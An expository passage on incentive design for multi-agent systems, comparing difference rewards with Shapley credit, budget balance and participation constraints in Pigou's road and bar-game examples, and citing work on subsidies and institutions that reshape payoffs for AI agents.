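If the rewards are actual money, someone has to fund them. Difference rewards need not add up to the welfare they are based on. At mutual cooperation, for example, they sum to 2, while the total payoff is 4. The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join, and these credits add up to the total. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's Shapley credit is 6.67 and its difference reward is 10. Dividing the total exactly can weaken incentives, though, because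 the Shapley credit is no longer the total minus a term outside the agent's control.

Agents without a common owner must also be willing to take part. With the toll on Pigou's roads, drivers on the second road spend half an hour travelling and pay a toll worth another half hour. Everyone's cost is still an hour, so the drivers gain nothing unless the operator returns the revenue. If it shares the revenue equally among all drivers, each one's cost falls to 45 minutes. In the bar game, the other 18 agents would have to compensate the 42 on the crowded night, which is possible only if enjoyment can be converted into payments.

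*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) includes such limits in the design problem. It looks for incentives that make the best attainable outcome an equilibrium while leaving no participant worse off and balancing the budget. It also finds that the choice of welfare function restricts which individual outcomes are achievable.

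Even a crude payment can help when the direction of the harm is clear. In a simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), an agent that learns from its own reward nearly always picks a fast action that lets pollution build up. A simple subsidy for cleaner behaviour reduces the pollution and raises total welfare. *Institutional AI* (2026) predicts that the most significant safety problems with AI agents in general will come from games where individual incentives produce collective harm, and argues for institutions that change the payoffs.

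An institution of this kind needs lasting authority over the agents, because the incentive it corrects doesn't go away. If the operator of Pigou's roads removed the toll once traffic had divided evenly, any driver on the slower road could save half an hour by switching.
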